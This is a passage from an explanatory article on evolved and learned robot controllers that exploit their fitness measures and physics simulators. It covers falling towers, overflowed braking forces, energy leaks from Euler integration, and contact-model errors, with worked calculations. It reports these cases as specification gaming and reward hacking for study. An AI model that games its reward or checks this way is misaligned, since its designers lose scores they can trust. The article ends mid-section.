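# Evolved controllers that exploit their physics simulator

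## Evolving controllers in a physics simulator

An evolved controller is a program or neural network that moves a body, usually a simulated one, and is produced by a search process rather than designed by hand. The search tries many candidates, keeps the ones with the best scores and alters them to make more. Karl Sims, who worked in computer graphics, published the best-known experiments of this kind in 1994. Sims evolved creatures made of jointed blocks, body and controller together, and scored each on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Over the generations, the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over when a trial began, rather than developing the clever limbs or snakelike crawling Sims had hoped for. Lehman, Clune and colleagues add in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that some somersaulted, which kept their forward speed up for longer.

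The simulator correctly modeled toppling as fast, but other creatures in the same project moved in ways no real body could. Some swimmers got their speed by twitching small body parts, using energy that came from errors in the simulator's arithmetic. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* still offers a reel of bloopers showing "unexpected methods of cheating". Whether a falling tower and a twitching swimmer are the same kind of failure depends on how each gets its score, which involves two loops, one running inside the other.

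### The evolutionary loop

The outer loop is the evolutionary algorithm, which scores a population of candidates, keeps the best and varies them to make the next generation. The score comes from the fitness function, a formula the researcher writes to represent the goal. For a legged robot, an obvious choice is the distance it covers before it falls. Anything else the researcher wants, such as for the robot to stay upright or use its legs, affects the search only if it is part of the formula or the trial conditions.

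Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000. Their runs, described in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, typically used a population of 300 and lasted 50 to 100 generations. The top 20% of each generation passed unaltered into the next. To fill the remaining places, the algorithm repeatedly drew two creatures and selected the fitter one with 90% probability. It copied the selected creature in 40% of cases and otherwise combined it with a second parent from the top 20%. Each newcomer received two random mutations on average.

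That comes to between 12,000 and 24,000 new creatures in a run of four to eight hours. Nobody watches them all, and the algorithm's only information about each creature is the number computed at the end of its trial.

Researchers still work this way. *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025) describes soft two-dimensional robots made of small square cells. The robots have to reach a target on flat ground, and a small penalty at every time step favours faster ones. Each mutation changes either the controller or one cell of the body. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) uses the same simulator, EvoGym, with bodies on a five-by-five grid. That grid allows more than 10<sup>17</sup> designs, which is a good reason to automate the search and also why no one can foresee which design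 will score best.

### The simulator loop

Every one of those trials runs inside a physics simulator, software that advances bodies through time in small steps. The interval between two successive calculations is the time step. Simulators differ in the details and the order, but one step goes roughly like this:

1. The controller sets the muscle or motor forces. Under closed-loop control it responds to sensor readings, while under open-loop control it follows a fixed rhythm without sensing anything.
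2. The simulator adds the other forces, such as gravity, friction and the drag of water, and works out each part's acceleration from the total.
3. The integrator, the rule for getting from the present state to the next one, computes new velocities and positions. The simplest such rule, Euler's method, multiplies by the time step *h* and adds: new velocity = *v* + *ah*, and new position = *x* + *vh*.
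4. The contact model checks which bodies touch or overlap and computes the forces between them, which enter the next step.

The simulator's calculations are approximate. Euler's method, for instance, treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each time step, although both can change. A smaller step reduces the error but makes every trial slower, and Taylor and Massey describe their step, generally 0.05 seconds, as a compromise. Their trials lasted 10 to 50 simulated seconds, or 200 to 1,000 steps each, so a single run could include millions of steps, with oddly shaped bodies moving in many unusual ways. If some rare posture or violent movement disrupts the calculation, a few creatures will probably run into it. If the disruption raises their score, the algorithm makes more creatures like them. Taylor and Massey also tried other commercial physics engines and found weaknesses in all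 of them, which they thought an evolutionary algorithm would "almost inevitably" hit.

### Wrong measure, wrong physics, narrow conditions

A winning controller can let its designer down in three quite different ways. They call for different repairs, so it's worth keeping them apart.

**The measure is wrong.** In these cases, the simulator computes the motion correctly, but the fitness function rewards something other than the task. Sims's falling creatures are an example. They won because a rigid pole that topples about its foot moves its middle sideways by half the pole's height. A ten-metre tower therefore moves five metres in a ten-second trial, an average of half a metre per second, without using any muscles, and a taller tower does better. Sims fixed this by first running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until each creature's centre of mass had settled as low as it would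 go, and only then starting the clock.

Peter Krcah ran into the same trouble with jumping. As Lehman and colleagues tell it, Krcah first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were respectable jumpers, about 15 cm tall, that got some 7 cm off the ground, but now and then the search produced a tall tower that simply stood there. So Krcah changed the formula to follow the block that had been closest to the ground at the start, and to score how high that block rose. The new scores were nearly ten times better. The creatures behind them had a few large blocks for a head on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot, which was the part that counted, swung up into the air. (Scoring whichever part was lowest at each instant would have given this trick next to nothing, because by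 then the head was near the floor.)

Taylor and Massey found similar loopholes when evolving creatures to swim. Some creatures gave one good push and then drifted. Others started the trial folded up and unfolded in one direction, which moved the centre of mass without the creature going anywhere. These tricks outscored almost everything else in the early generations, and once they had spread through a population, real swimming was often hard to evolve from them.

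A simulator exploit is a behaviour whose score depends on something the simulator gets wrong. The fitness function may be sensible, but the motion it scores couldn't happen in reality. Sims's twitching swimmers are the classic example. In a 1997 case that involved no simulated creature, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, where the plane hooks a cable and the software sets the pressure on the two drums that hold the cable. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt suspected a bug and found one in the force calculation. The evolved software produced a force so large that the number overflowed to zero, so the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score.

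**The test conditions are too narrow.** A controller can suit one patch of ground or one starting position and be useless elsewhere, even when the physics and the fitness measure are correct. A trial's limited length alone can cause this problem. Taylor and Massey write that however long they tested a creature, they could never be sure it would go on behaving the same way.

The purest example used a real reconfigurable chip instead of a simulator. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on the chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. According to Lehman and colleagues, the circuit also depended on the temperature of the laboratory and on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. It performed worse when Thompson disabled elements that seemed unconnected to the working circuit. The circuit had evolved under only one set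 of conditions, and simulation errors played no part because the physics was real.

A rough way to classify a new case is to imagine building the evolved winner in the real world. One of Sims's towers would fall over just as fast there, so the fault lies in the measure. A twitching swimmer would stay where it was, which points to an error in the simulator. Thompson's circuit would work until the room warmed up, because it evolved under narrow conditions. Some cases are harder to classify. The one-push swimmers show a bad measure if the fault lies in scoring total distance, but narrow conditions if a longer trial would have weeded them out, which Taylor and Massey thought possible in at least some runs.

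Researchers also disagree about whether to call these failures specification gaming, overfitting or modelling error. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) count the training environment as part of what the designer specifies, which would make all of these failures specification gaming.

### A surprise that was not a failure

Some of the odd controllers that win in simulation are good ones. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) wanted a six-legged robot that could find a new way to walk within two minutes of breaking a leg, so they first built a large collection of different gaits in simulation. The robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers described each gait. The algorithm sorted gaits by the share of time that each foot spent on the ground, using five levels from 0 to 1, and kept the fastest gait it found for each of the 15,625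 possible combinations. After 40 million trials, which took about two weeks on one computer, it had found gaits for around 13,000 of them.

Lehman and colleagues report that the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. This filled the one combination the team had assumed would stay empty, in which no foot ever touches the ground.

Walking on elbows resembles the behavior of Krcah's pole flippers but differs from it, because the researchers wanted a variety of gaits, including ones that work when feet can't be used. No one has identified a false force or free energy that the gait depends on, though it was a gait of the simulated robot. The measure also ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the robot could start the trial on its feet. The researchers excluded this period on purpose, to judge the settled gait rather than the starting pose,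 though a strict reader might call it a loophole. They were happy with the result.

So whether a controller's solution counts as an exploit depends partly on what the designer wanted, which a simulator cannot compute. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with desirable ones, such as Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, at one end. They acknowledge that they have no objective way to separate desirable solutions from undesirable ones.

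### The reality gap

For anyone who means to build the robot, the worry is transfer: whether a controller keeps its performance on other terrain, in another simulator or on real hardware. The reality gap is the difference between a controller's performance in simulation and its performance on the real robot. Usage varies a little. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) reserves the phrase for the mismatch between the two environments and calls the difference in scores the performance gap. For a controller π with expected score *J*, that is

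*G*(π) = |*J*<sub>sim</sub>(π) − *J*<sub>real</sub>(π)|.

The distinction is useful because a simulator can be wrong about many things that a given controller never relies on. The review therefore treats a perfect copy of reality as unachievable in practice and unnecessary for good transfer.

*Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) measured the difference between simulated and real performance on a four-legged robot with eight joints. The controllers were simple rhythms with two adjustable parameters, and fitness was the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best controllers averaged 1,294 mm in simulation but 411 mm on the robot, less than a third as far. The standard deviation was 55 mm in simulation and 425 mm on the robot, so controllers that looked nearly interchangeable in simulation performed very differently in reality, and their simulated scores were of little use in predicting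 which of them could walk. Many parameter settings gave more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the robot, but the search selected others that scored higher in simulation.

A gap like this doesn't prove an exploit, since a merely inaccurate simulator would produce one too, but selection widens it. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) describes evolved robots as finely tuned to their simulator, including the places where it differs from the real world. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) gives much the same explanation for why transfer is among the biggest challenges in the field. Evolving on the real robot avoids this problem, and many early experimenters did so, but real trials are slow, and the hardware wears out or breaks while the search is still testing bad controllers. If the fitness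 measure is wrong, there may be no gap at all. The tower falls over in both simulation and reality, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Where the anecdotes come from

Many of these stories circulated by word of mouth for years, as light relief in talks. To get them on paper, Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists for people who work on digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes in 2020, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. The people behind each chosen submission became co-authors, so Sims, Krcah, Feldt and Cully all put their names to the article that describes their experiments. That makes it good evidence that these things happened, and roughly as described. (Thompson is not among the authors. That story rests on earlier published work.)

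The collection is poor evidence of how often exploits happen. Its organisers call it a "greatest hits" collection, and no one counted the uneventful runs. Not all 32 cases are failures, since the article also covers solutions that were better than anyone expected and parallels with biology. Exploits are also underreported, because papers tend to describe the final experiment that worked and leave out the bugs that came before it, so an unknown number never reached print. Lehman and colleagues believe that surprise is common, and given the range of laboratories and tasks they may well be right, but their collection can't show how common. They suggest surveying practitioners next, but note that a survey would also depend on self-reports.

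## Energy gained from numerical integration errors

Sims's twitching swimmers got their "free energy" from errors in Euler's method, which the simulator used at first. Lehman and colleagues report that the method worked well for typical motion, but that errors could build up enough during fast motion to push the swimmers through the water at unrealistic speeds.

Sims wrote in 1994 that bugs that leak energy, and even rounding errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". Sims called this a lazy but amusing way to debug a simulator, and not necessarily the most practical. One project can't establish that such exploitation is inevitable, but a short calculation shows that Euler's method adds more energy the faster a part oscillates, so a search that rewards speed can easily find this particular error.

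### The leak in one oscillating part

Take a body part that swings back and forth as if on a spring, with no friction or drag. Its acceleration is −ω²*x*, where *x* is its distance from the middle of the swing and ω is its angular frequency in radians per second. (One full swing per second is about 6.3 rad/s.) For each unit of mass, its energy is

*E* = ½(*v*² + ω²*x*²).

The *v*² term is the energy of motion, and the ω²*x*² term is the energy stored in the spring. In a real frictionless spring the total never changes. Euler's method, or explicit Euler in full, computes the new position and velocity from the old values alone:

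*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x* + *hv*

*v*<sub>new</sub> = *v* − *h*ω²*x*

Now put the new values into the energy formula. Squaring them produces two cross terms, +2*h*ω²*xv* and −2*h*ω²*xv*, which cancel. What remains is

*E*<sub>new</sub> = *E* × (1 + (ω*h*)²).

On a graph of ω*x* against *v*, the true motion follows a circle, and a bigger circle means more energy. An Euler step follows the tangent in a straight line, so it always ends outside the circle. Every step therefore adds energy, wherever the part is in its swing, and the errors never cancel out.

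With a time step of 0.01 seconds, a simulated second takes 100 steps. A part swinging at 1 rad/s has its energy multiplied by 1.0001 at each step, so it gains about 1% a second. At 10 rad/s the multiplier is 1.01, and after one second the part has about 2.7 times its original energy. Over a ten-second trial, the slow part gains roughly 10%, while the fast one would end up with about 21,000 times its original energy if nothing limited the growth. Doubling the frequency roughly quadruples the growth rate, while halving the time step only halves it.

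In water, drag counteracts this energy gain. If drag slows the part at a rate of *c* times its velocity, the part's energy is multiplied by an average of 1 − *ch* + (ω*h*)² per step, so it gains energy whenever ω²*h* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 1 per second, real drag would remove about 63% of the part's energy every second. With a 0.01-second step, the break-even point is 10 rad/s. Parts that swing more slowly than that lose energy, as they should, but a little too slowly, while faster ones gain energy.

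Selection can exploit these errors gradually, because a mutation that makes a part oscillate slightly faster gives it slightly more energy. If the extra movement pushes the creature along, its score goes up. In Sims's model, the water resisted each moving surface in proportion to its area and speed, so a part with more energy pushed harder. The model limited the strength of the muscles but not the energy added by the integrator.

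The rules for muscle strength probably explain why the swimmers twitched *small* parts. Strength depended on cross-sectional area and mass on volume, so halving every dimension of a part left it with a quarter of the strength but an eighth of the mass, and its muscle could give it twice the acceleration. Sims's creatures also had the spring-like forces that the calculation needs. A joint that bent past its limit met a restoring spring, and a controller that sensed the joint's angle could push it back towards the middle. Lehman and colleagues give no energy measurements for the swimmers, so the single spring illustrates how integration errors can add energy but doesn't reconstruct what any one creature did.

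### What better integrators do to the energy

The cheapest repair changes one symbol. Semi-implicit Euler computes the new velocity first and then uses that velocity, instead of the old one, to move the part:

*x*<sub>new</sub> = *x* + *hv*<sub>new</sub>

Semi-implicit Euler removes the steady energy gain without an extra force calculation. For the same spring, it keeps the quantity *v*² + ω²*x*² − *h*ω²*xv* exactly constant. The true energy is proportional to the first two terms, so it oscillates slightly but doesn't drift. With ω = 10 rad/s and a time step *h* of 0.01 seconds, the energy stays within about 5% of a fixed level.

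The midpoint method and fourth-order Runge-Kutta (RK4) sample the forces more than once per step. The midpoint method takes half an Euler step, calculates the forces there, and uses them for the whole step from the starting point. RK4 calculates the forces once at the start, twice near the middle and once at the end, then averages the four results, giving the two middle ones double weight. On the undamped spring, the four integrators compare as follows.

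| Integrator | Force calculations per step | Energy multiplier per step | Change in one second at ω = 10 rad/s, *h* = 0.01 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 1 | 1 + (ω*h*)² | grows 2.7-fold |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 1 | averages 1 | wobbles by about 5%, no drift |
| Midpoint | 2 | 1 + (ω*h*)⁴/4 | gains 0.25% |
| RK4 | 4 | 1 − (ω*h*)⁶/72 + (ω*h*)⁸/576 | loses 0.00014% |

The midpoint method still adds energy that a twitching creature can use, but far more slowly. RK4 removes a tiny amount of energy until ω*h* exceeds about 2.83, when the last term of its energy error dominates and the energy grows rapidly. Semi-implicit Euler also has a stability limit, at ω*h* = 2. With a 0.01-second step, that limit is 200 rad/s, or about 32 swings a second, which a search can exceed by building tiny parts with strong springs.

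Semi-implicit Euler is in everyday use. *Numerical Methods Primer* describes it as the default scheme in the robotics simulator DART, which updates the velocities, corrects them for joints and contacts, then updates the positions. Another physics simulator, ArtiSynth, offers both kinds of Euler, called "forward" and "symplectic". According to its manual, *Mechanical Models II*, the symplectic method conserves energy better, but both are unstable for stiff systems, which have very strong springs and therefore very high frequencies.

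A better integrator doesn't always eliminate the energy gained from integration errors. With the midpoint method, the gain grows with the fourth power of frequency, so a search that can raise the frequency can get some of it back. With a step of 0.02 seconds, the energy of an undamped part swinging at 30 rad/s (about five swings a second) would grow nearly fivefold every second.

The result for semi-implicit Euler also depends on the spring being undisturbed and its mass being fixed. A walking or swimming creature meets neither condition, because its controller keeps changing the forces and its inertia changes whenever it bends a joint, as a skater's does when they pull in their arms. Variational integrators, which are designed to respect the conservation laws of mechanics, can handle this, but according to the documentation for MuJoCo, a simulator that many robotics researchers use, they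 must then be implicit. This means that the new state appears on both sides of the equation, and the simulator has to solve for it at every time step. Contact with the ground introduces further errors, because a foot can sink into the floor between time steps.

Sims moved to a better integration method. The simulator he described in 1994 used a fourth-order Runge-Kutta integrator with an extra force calculation to estimate the error, and it shortened the step when the error was too large. It typically took one to five steps for each thirtieth of a second. Lehman and colleagues report that after Sims fixed this and other bugs, the creatures evolved many interesting ways of moving that didn't break the laws of physics. This is good evidence that the fixes worked well enough for those creatures, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the integrator.

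### The price of accuracy

People usually choose plain Euler for speed, since it needs only one force calculation per step. Sanders (2000), in *Evolving Locomotion Controllers for Virtual Creatures*, tested whether it is faster in practice. The creatures were two-dimensional bodies made of point masses and springs, and their muscles worked by changing a spring's rest length. For each integrator, Sanders found the largest time step at which the motion still looked stable, then timed a simulation at that step.

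| Integrator | Largest stable step (s) | Running time at that step (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 0.0075 | 29 |
| Midpoint | 0.045 | 10.2 |
| RK4 | 0.08 | 12.1 |

Each explicit Euler step takes little computation, but the steps have to be so short that the method needs about 133 force calculations per simulated second at these limits, compared with 44 for midpoint and 50 for RK4. Sanders chose the midpoint method. For creatures like these, replacing explicit Euler made the simulation both faster and more accurate.

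However, Sanders judged the animation by eye and says the tolerance was "rather vague". A simulation can look stable while its energy grows by 1% a second. An evolutionary algorithm compares scores, so it can accumulate a small, steady advantage that a viewer would miss.

MuJoCo's documentation mentions another drawback of Runge-Kutta for anyone evolving controllers. MuJoCo's implementation has to evaluate the whole dynamics, including the controller, several times per step. A controller with an internal clock or memory could therefore update it several times per step instead of once, unless the programmer guards against this.

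Another option is an adaptive time step. Sanders tested this by computing each step once at full length and again as two half-steps, then using the difference between the results to set the length of the next step. Over five simulations, the adaptive version took an average of 26 seconds, compared with 21 for a fixed step of 0.02 seconds, although it was faster in two of them. More than 97% of the adaptive steps were between 0.04 and 0.08 seconds long, so there were few calm stretches where the method could save time. Sanders kept the fixed step, which seemed at least as accurate. That choice is sensible for ordinary motion, but less so when a search may produce a rare violent movement, because that is when an adaptive step is most useful.

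Sanders also blocked a source of free energy unrelated to the integrator. If a controller could change a spring's resting length instantly, the spring would immediately gain energy that a muscle would need time to supply. Sanders's program therefore moved the resting length gradually towards the controller's target value. The springs were also damped, which suppressed fast oscillations and would have absorbed at least part of any spurious energy.

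### Creatures that exploded

Numerical errors sometimes break a creature apart instead of helping it move. Taylor and Massey limited the forces on their creatures' joints, but some creatures still evolved movements too violent for the physics engine to handle at its 0.05-second time step. Errors accumulated until the engine could no longer find forces that would hold the joints together. The integrator then produced wrong velocities, and the body parts flew off in random directions.

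A creature that explodes can travel far, so a fitness function based on distance could easily reward explosions. Taylor and Massey therefore stopped the trial of any creature whose speeds showed that it had exploded. Their engine also issued warnings when trouble was close, and they stopped any creature that caused too many warnings.

These checks take little computation and catch the worst cases. They might miss a twitching swimmer whose joints hold together and whose speed looks impressive but plausible.

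### When a number gets too big

Overflow is a cruder arithmetic failure, and changing the integrator doesn't prevent it. It happens when a result doesn't fit in the fixed amount of memory a computer uses to store a number. For example, a 16-bit counter can hold values up to 65,535, and adding one to that takes it back to zero.

An overflow gave the evolved aircraft brakes their suspiciously perfect scores. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), the software had to stop aircraft weighing 4,000 to 25,000 kg and arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, without exceeding the limits of the brake, the aircraft or the pilot. (Feldt places the system on a runway, while the later anecdote places it on an aircraft carrier.) Feldt wanted many different programs for the same job, hoping they would fail on different landings so that a vote among them could correct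 individual errors. He ran the experiment five times at each of 16 settings and tested the resulting 80 programs on the same 10,000 cases.

Because the largest forces could wrap round to zero, an impossibly hard stop could score perfectly, although a hard stop would score badly. The search therefore couldn't improve gradually towards the error, as it can with the leak in Euler's method, where a slightly faster twitch brings a slightly higher score. It still found the error almost immediately, presumably because random braking programs often apply absurd pressures. Lehman and colleagues call the error a floating-point overflow, which is a little odd, since whole-number formats wrap round but standard floating-point arithmetic gives infinity.

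Feldt (1998) calls the evaluation environment "a single point of failure" because it scores every program. This undermines the idea of safety through variety, because eighty programs could differ in every line and still share a flaw if they were all scored with the same faulty force calculation. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) proposed evolving programs early in a project to find out which inputs are difficult and what each requirement costs.

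A later overflow was much easier to notice. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged body in the MuJoCo simulator that is supposed to run as fast as possible. Its controller learned by trial and error instead of evolving, but an automatic search, evolutionary in one version, adjusted the settings of the learning process.

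Some of the cheetahs stumbled, flipped over and learned to turn the fall into a cartwheel. By chaining cartwheels, they built up far more speed than they could by running. Running agents typically scored around 10,000, while the best cartwheelers reached about 50,000. The simulator then stopped with a warning about an infinite or huge acceleration, in one case about 40 simulated seconds into a run. One search method, which could return agents to earlier settings, mostly missed the cartwheel because it replaced stumbling agents before they could learn to cartwheel.

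These agents earned their points from the speed they reached before the overflow stopped their training. It is less clear how much of that speed came from simulator errors. The researchers have described the cause both as a cartwheel too fast for the simulator to keep up with and as a bug that let forward speed grow without limit. If the cartwheel was simply too fast, it may have been legitimate simulated physics for most of its run, and the problem was that the reward measured speed without requiring the agents to run. If a bug produced the speed, the agents were exploiting the simulator. Repeating the cartwheel with half the time step would help distinguish the two, because speed that came from integration errors should change noticeably.

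## False forces from collision and contact handling

A simulated creature can also gain energy from errors in how the simulator handles contact with the ground. Real contact forces come from atoms that repel each other at very short range and from microscopic bumps that catch as surfaces slide, which is far too much detail for a robot simulator to compute. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains that practical contact models imitate only the visible effects, which are that surfaces don't pass through each other and that sliding surfaces lose energy. Every model takes shortcuts, and if a shortcut produces a force that is too strong, too early or in the wrong direction, a controller can exploit it.

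### How a simulator finds a contact

The simulator computes contact forces from the results of collision detection. For each pair of shapes that touch or nearly touch, collision detection gives the distance between them (negative if they overlap), a point on each surface, and the contact normal, which is the direction that separates them.

A simulator normally checks for collisions once per time step. A foot moving down at 1 m/s covers a centimetre in 0.01 seconds, so it can be just above the floor at one check and nearly a centimetre inside it at the next. A fast, thin object can pass through the floor between checks, which engineers call tunnelling. According to *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023), simulators that advance in fixed steps can't avoid some penetration without extra collision checks that take too much computation for most robotics work.

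NVIDIA's PhysX engine offers continuous collision detection, which checks for impacts along an object's path between two simulation steps. But NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection* tells users to switch it on in three places, and the engine disables it between the linked parts of a single robot.

Collision detection can also get the geometry wrong, especially near sharp edges. If a contact normal points the wrong way, the resulting force will be wrong even if the force calculation is perfect. Beker and colleagues cite Erleben's comparison of eight ways to generate contact points, none of which gave correct results in every test.

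### Which laws the engines bend

Le Lidec and colleagues start from three laws for rigid contact. Under the Signorini condition, surfaces can push but not pull, and they stop pushing as soon as they separate. If λ is the normal force and *c* is the speed at which the surfaces move apart, then

λ ≥ 0, *c* ≥ 0 and λ*c* = 0.

A rigid, motionless floor never adds energy to a foot by pushing it upwards, because power is force times speed and the floor doesn't move. Coulomb's law limits friction to the normal force times a coefficient μ, with the same limit in every direction along the surface. Under the maximum dissipation principle, friction at a sliding contact removes as much energy as it can, so it points directly against the sliding.

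The simplest contact model, the penalty spring, lets shapes overlap and pushes them apart with a force that grows with the overlap depth *d*, for example *F* = *kd*, usually with some damping. It departs from the Signorini condition because the spring keeps pushing while the shapes separate. This is harmless if the spring returns only the energy that the body put in by pressing on it. MuJoCo's *Computation* also objects that the spring force depends on position and velocity but ignores the other forces on the body, so each step introduces an error that later steps have to correct, and the simulation can become unstable.

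A constraint solver computes the forces at all the contacts together, so that the motion at the end of the step will obey the three contact laws. Satisfying all three is a hard mathematical problem, so most engines relax at least one.

| Contact model | Simulators | Law it bends | Possible false effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty spring | Drake, in tests from 2021 | Signorini, and Coulomb through smoothed friction | Bodies overlap, and the contact pushes as they separate |
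| Linear complementarity | Bullet, ODE, DART, PhysX | Coulomb and maximum dissipation | Friction depends on direction |
| Cone complementarity | MuJoCo, later versions of Drake | Signorini | A sliding body gets a push before it touches |
| RaiSim's model | RaiSim | Maximum dissipation | Friction may not point directly against the sliding |

The 2021 entry comes from *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021), and the others follow Le Lidec and colleagues.

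The linear method replaces Coulomb's round limit on friction with a square one. If the sides of the square are at the correct limit, its corners are 41% further from the center, so a foot pushing diagonally can get 41% more grip than it should.

With the cone method, a sliding body interacts with the floor from a distance of *h*μ*v*, where *h* is the time step, μ the friction coefficient and *v* the sliding speed. At 2 m/s, with μ = 0.5 and a time step of 0.01 seconds, the gap is 1 cm. Le Lidec and colleagues note that the normal force then has positive power, so the floor adds energy to the body's motion away from it. They add that the effect appears only during sliding and shrinks with the time step, and that researchers still disagree about whether it matters for robotics.

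MuJoCo's developers defend the approximation's departure from the rigid law as more realistic for soft contacts, because real materials deform and a soft surface that springs back does push on a body as the two move apart. That's a good argument for softness in general, but it doesn't justify a particular amount. Le Lidec and colleagues object that MuJoCo sets one of its softening terms to make the equations easier to solve, with no physical basis for the value. The softening also lets bodies slip slightly when friction should hold them. An optional calculation suppresses the slip, but it occasionally makes complicated contacts unstable.

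### Softness and thresholds

When two shapes overlap, the engine has to set the speed at which it separates them. Removing an overlap of depth *d* in one time step of length *h* requires a speed of *d*/*h*, which is 1 m/s for a one-centimetre overlap and a 0.01-second step.

MuJoCo spreads the correction over several steps. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model*, which describes a simulator that follows MuJoCo's conventions, gives the target acceleration as

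*a* = −*b* × (rate of change of the violation) − *k* × (violation),

where the violation is the amount of overlap. These are the terms of a damped spring, tuned to close the overlap without overshooting. MuJoCo's default time constant is 0.02 seconds, according to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, the documentation of another simulator that can use MuJoCo's solver.

PhysX pushes overlapping bodies apart within a single step, up to a speed limit that the user can set. If the overlap isn't real, this can throw an object at high speed. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded a can leaving a basket at 22 m/s after PhysX reported a false overlap.

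Engines also use thresholds to decide when a contact begins. By default, PhysX starts generating contact points when two shapes come within 4 cm of each other. NVIDIA describes the force as rising smoothly from there until the shapes reach their resting distance, because a sudden force would make the simulation jitter unless the time step were tiny. MuJoCo similarly has a margin around each shape, inside which contact forces begin. *PhysX Configuration*, for NVIDIA's robot-training software Isaac Lab, gives an example for contact-heavy tasks that turns continuous collision detection off and sets a bounce threshold of 0.2 m/s, below which impacts don't bounce.

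These settings are reasonable compromises for ordinary motion, but they also affect what a search can exploit. *Physical AI* (2026) says that a learned controller can exploit overlapping bodies, spurious impulses and contacts that stick when they should slide, and that the time step, collision shapes, solver tolerance and softness determine which of these errors occur.

Researchers don't routinely check for false contact forces. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 learning methods for robot hands. Some papers reported how far a hand sank into the object it held, but none of them measured that depth in the physics simulation that produced the motion.

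### The energy in one missed collision

Suppose a 0.1 kg block hits a floor at 1 m/s. The simulator models the floor as a penalty spring with a stiffness *k* of 10,000 N/m and uses a time step of 0.01 seconds. The block arrives with ½*mv*² = 0.05 J of kinetic energy. A real spring of that stiffness would absorb this energy and stop the block after about 3 mm.

In the simulator, the block can be just above the floor at one step and 1 cm below the surface at the next, without anything having slowed it down. The spring now holds

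½*kd*² = ½ × 10,000 × 0.01² = 0.5 J,

ten times the energy that the block brought with it, and the block still has its original 0.05 J. Even if the simulator computed the rest of the bounce perfectly, the block would leave at 3.3 m/s and rise 56 cm. A lossless bounce would send it up 5 cm.

The depth is at most *vh*, so the ratio of free energy to arrival energy is

½*k*(*vh*)² ÷ ½*mv*² = *kh*²/*m*.

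The speed cancels out of this ratio, which is proportional to the square of the time step. Halving the step to 0.005 seconds cuts the free energy to a quarter, 0.125 J. At 0.001 seconds, it is 0.005 J, a tenth of the energy the block arrived with. For a block on a spring, *k*/*m* equals ω², so the ratio is the same (ω*h*)² that determines the energy gain in Euler's method.

The simulator makes a second error as the block rebounds. At a depth of 1 cm, the spring pushes with 100 N, and the simulator applies that force for the whole next step, although the block should leave the floor partway through. Under semi-implicit Euler, the block's velocity changes by 10 m/s, so it leaves at 9 m/s with about 80 times its original energy. With a step of 0.001 seconds, the bounce lasts about ten steps and this error mostly disappears.

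Damping and softer springs reduce these numbers. A block that crosses the surface late in a step sinks less than the full centimetre, but a controller that times its footfalls well could get close to the maximum at every landing.

### Soft robots that shed their cells

Nick Cheney and colleagues ran into this kind of error in 2013, when they were evolving the bodies of soft robots made of small cells. Their simulator didn't use the same time step for every robot, and that gave evolution a way to make the error bigger. As Lehman and colleagues tell it, the exploit worked like this:

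1. To save computing time, the simulator estimated how coarsely it could simulate each robot. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter time steps, so robots with fewer cells got longer ones.
2. Over the generations, the robots shrank to only a few cells, and their time steps grew.
3. During these long steps, the bottom cells sank into the floor before the simulator detected a collision.
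4. The physics engine then pushed the cells upwards to correct the overlap.
5. The push gave the robot energy that its own muscles hadn't supplied. Repeated pushes made it vibrate, and it drifted swiftly across the ground.

The rule in the first step makes sense when the robot's designer is a person with no reason to exploit it. Here, the search controlled the number of cells, so it also controlled the accuracy of the physics. The block example suggests why evolution could find this exploit gradually. Doubling the time step can quadruple the free energy, and a smaller body is lighter, which raises *kh*²/*m* further if the floor's stiffness stays the same. Losing a few cells could therefore bring a small benefit that grew as more were lost.

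Lehman and colleagues don't explain how an upward push became sideways travel. An uneven body landing on one edge first would probably be enough to cause it.

The team increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted the time-step calculation to reduce penetration. The last change deals most directly with the cause. Damping leaves the false push in place but makes it less useful, and it also hinders robots that hop without exploiting the error. The size limit rules out the bodies that had the longest time steps. Lehman and colleagues report the three changes together, so it isn't clear which helped most.

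### Jumpers, wall-climbers and a sliding walker

Sims encountered a cruder contact error in the 1990s, when he was evolving creatures to jump. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, it triggered a bug in the collision detection and response code and shot into the air. In a real body, the two parts would push on each other equally and the forces would cancel, so the collision couldn't lift the body off the ground. A shorter time step might not have helped, because the error came from a bug rather than a deliberate approximation.

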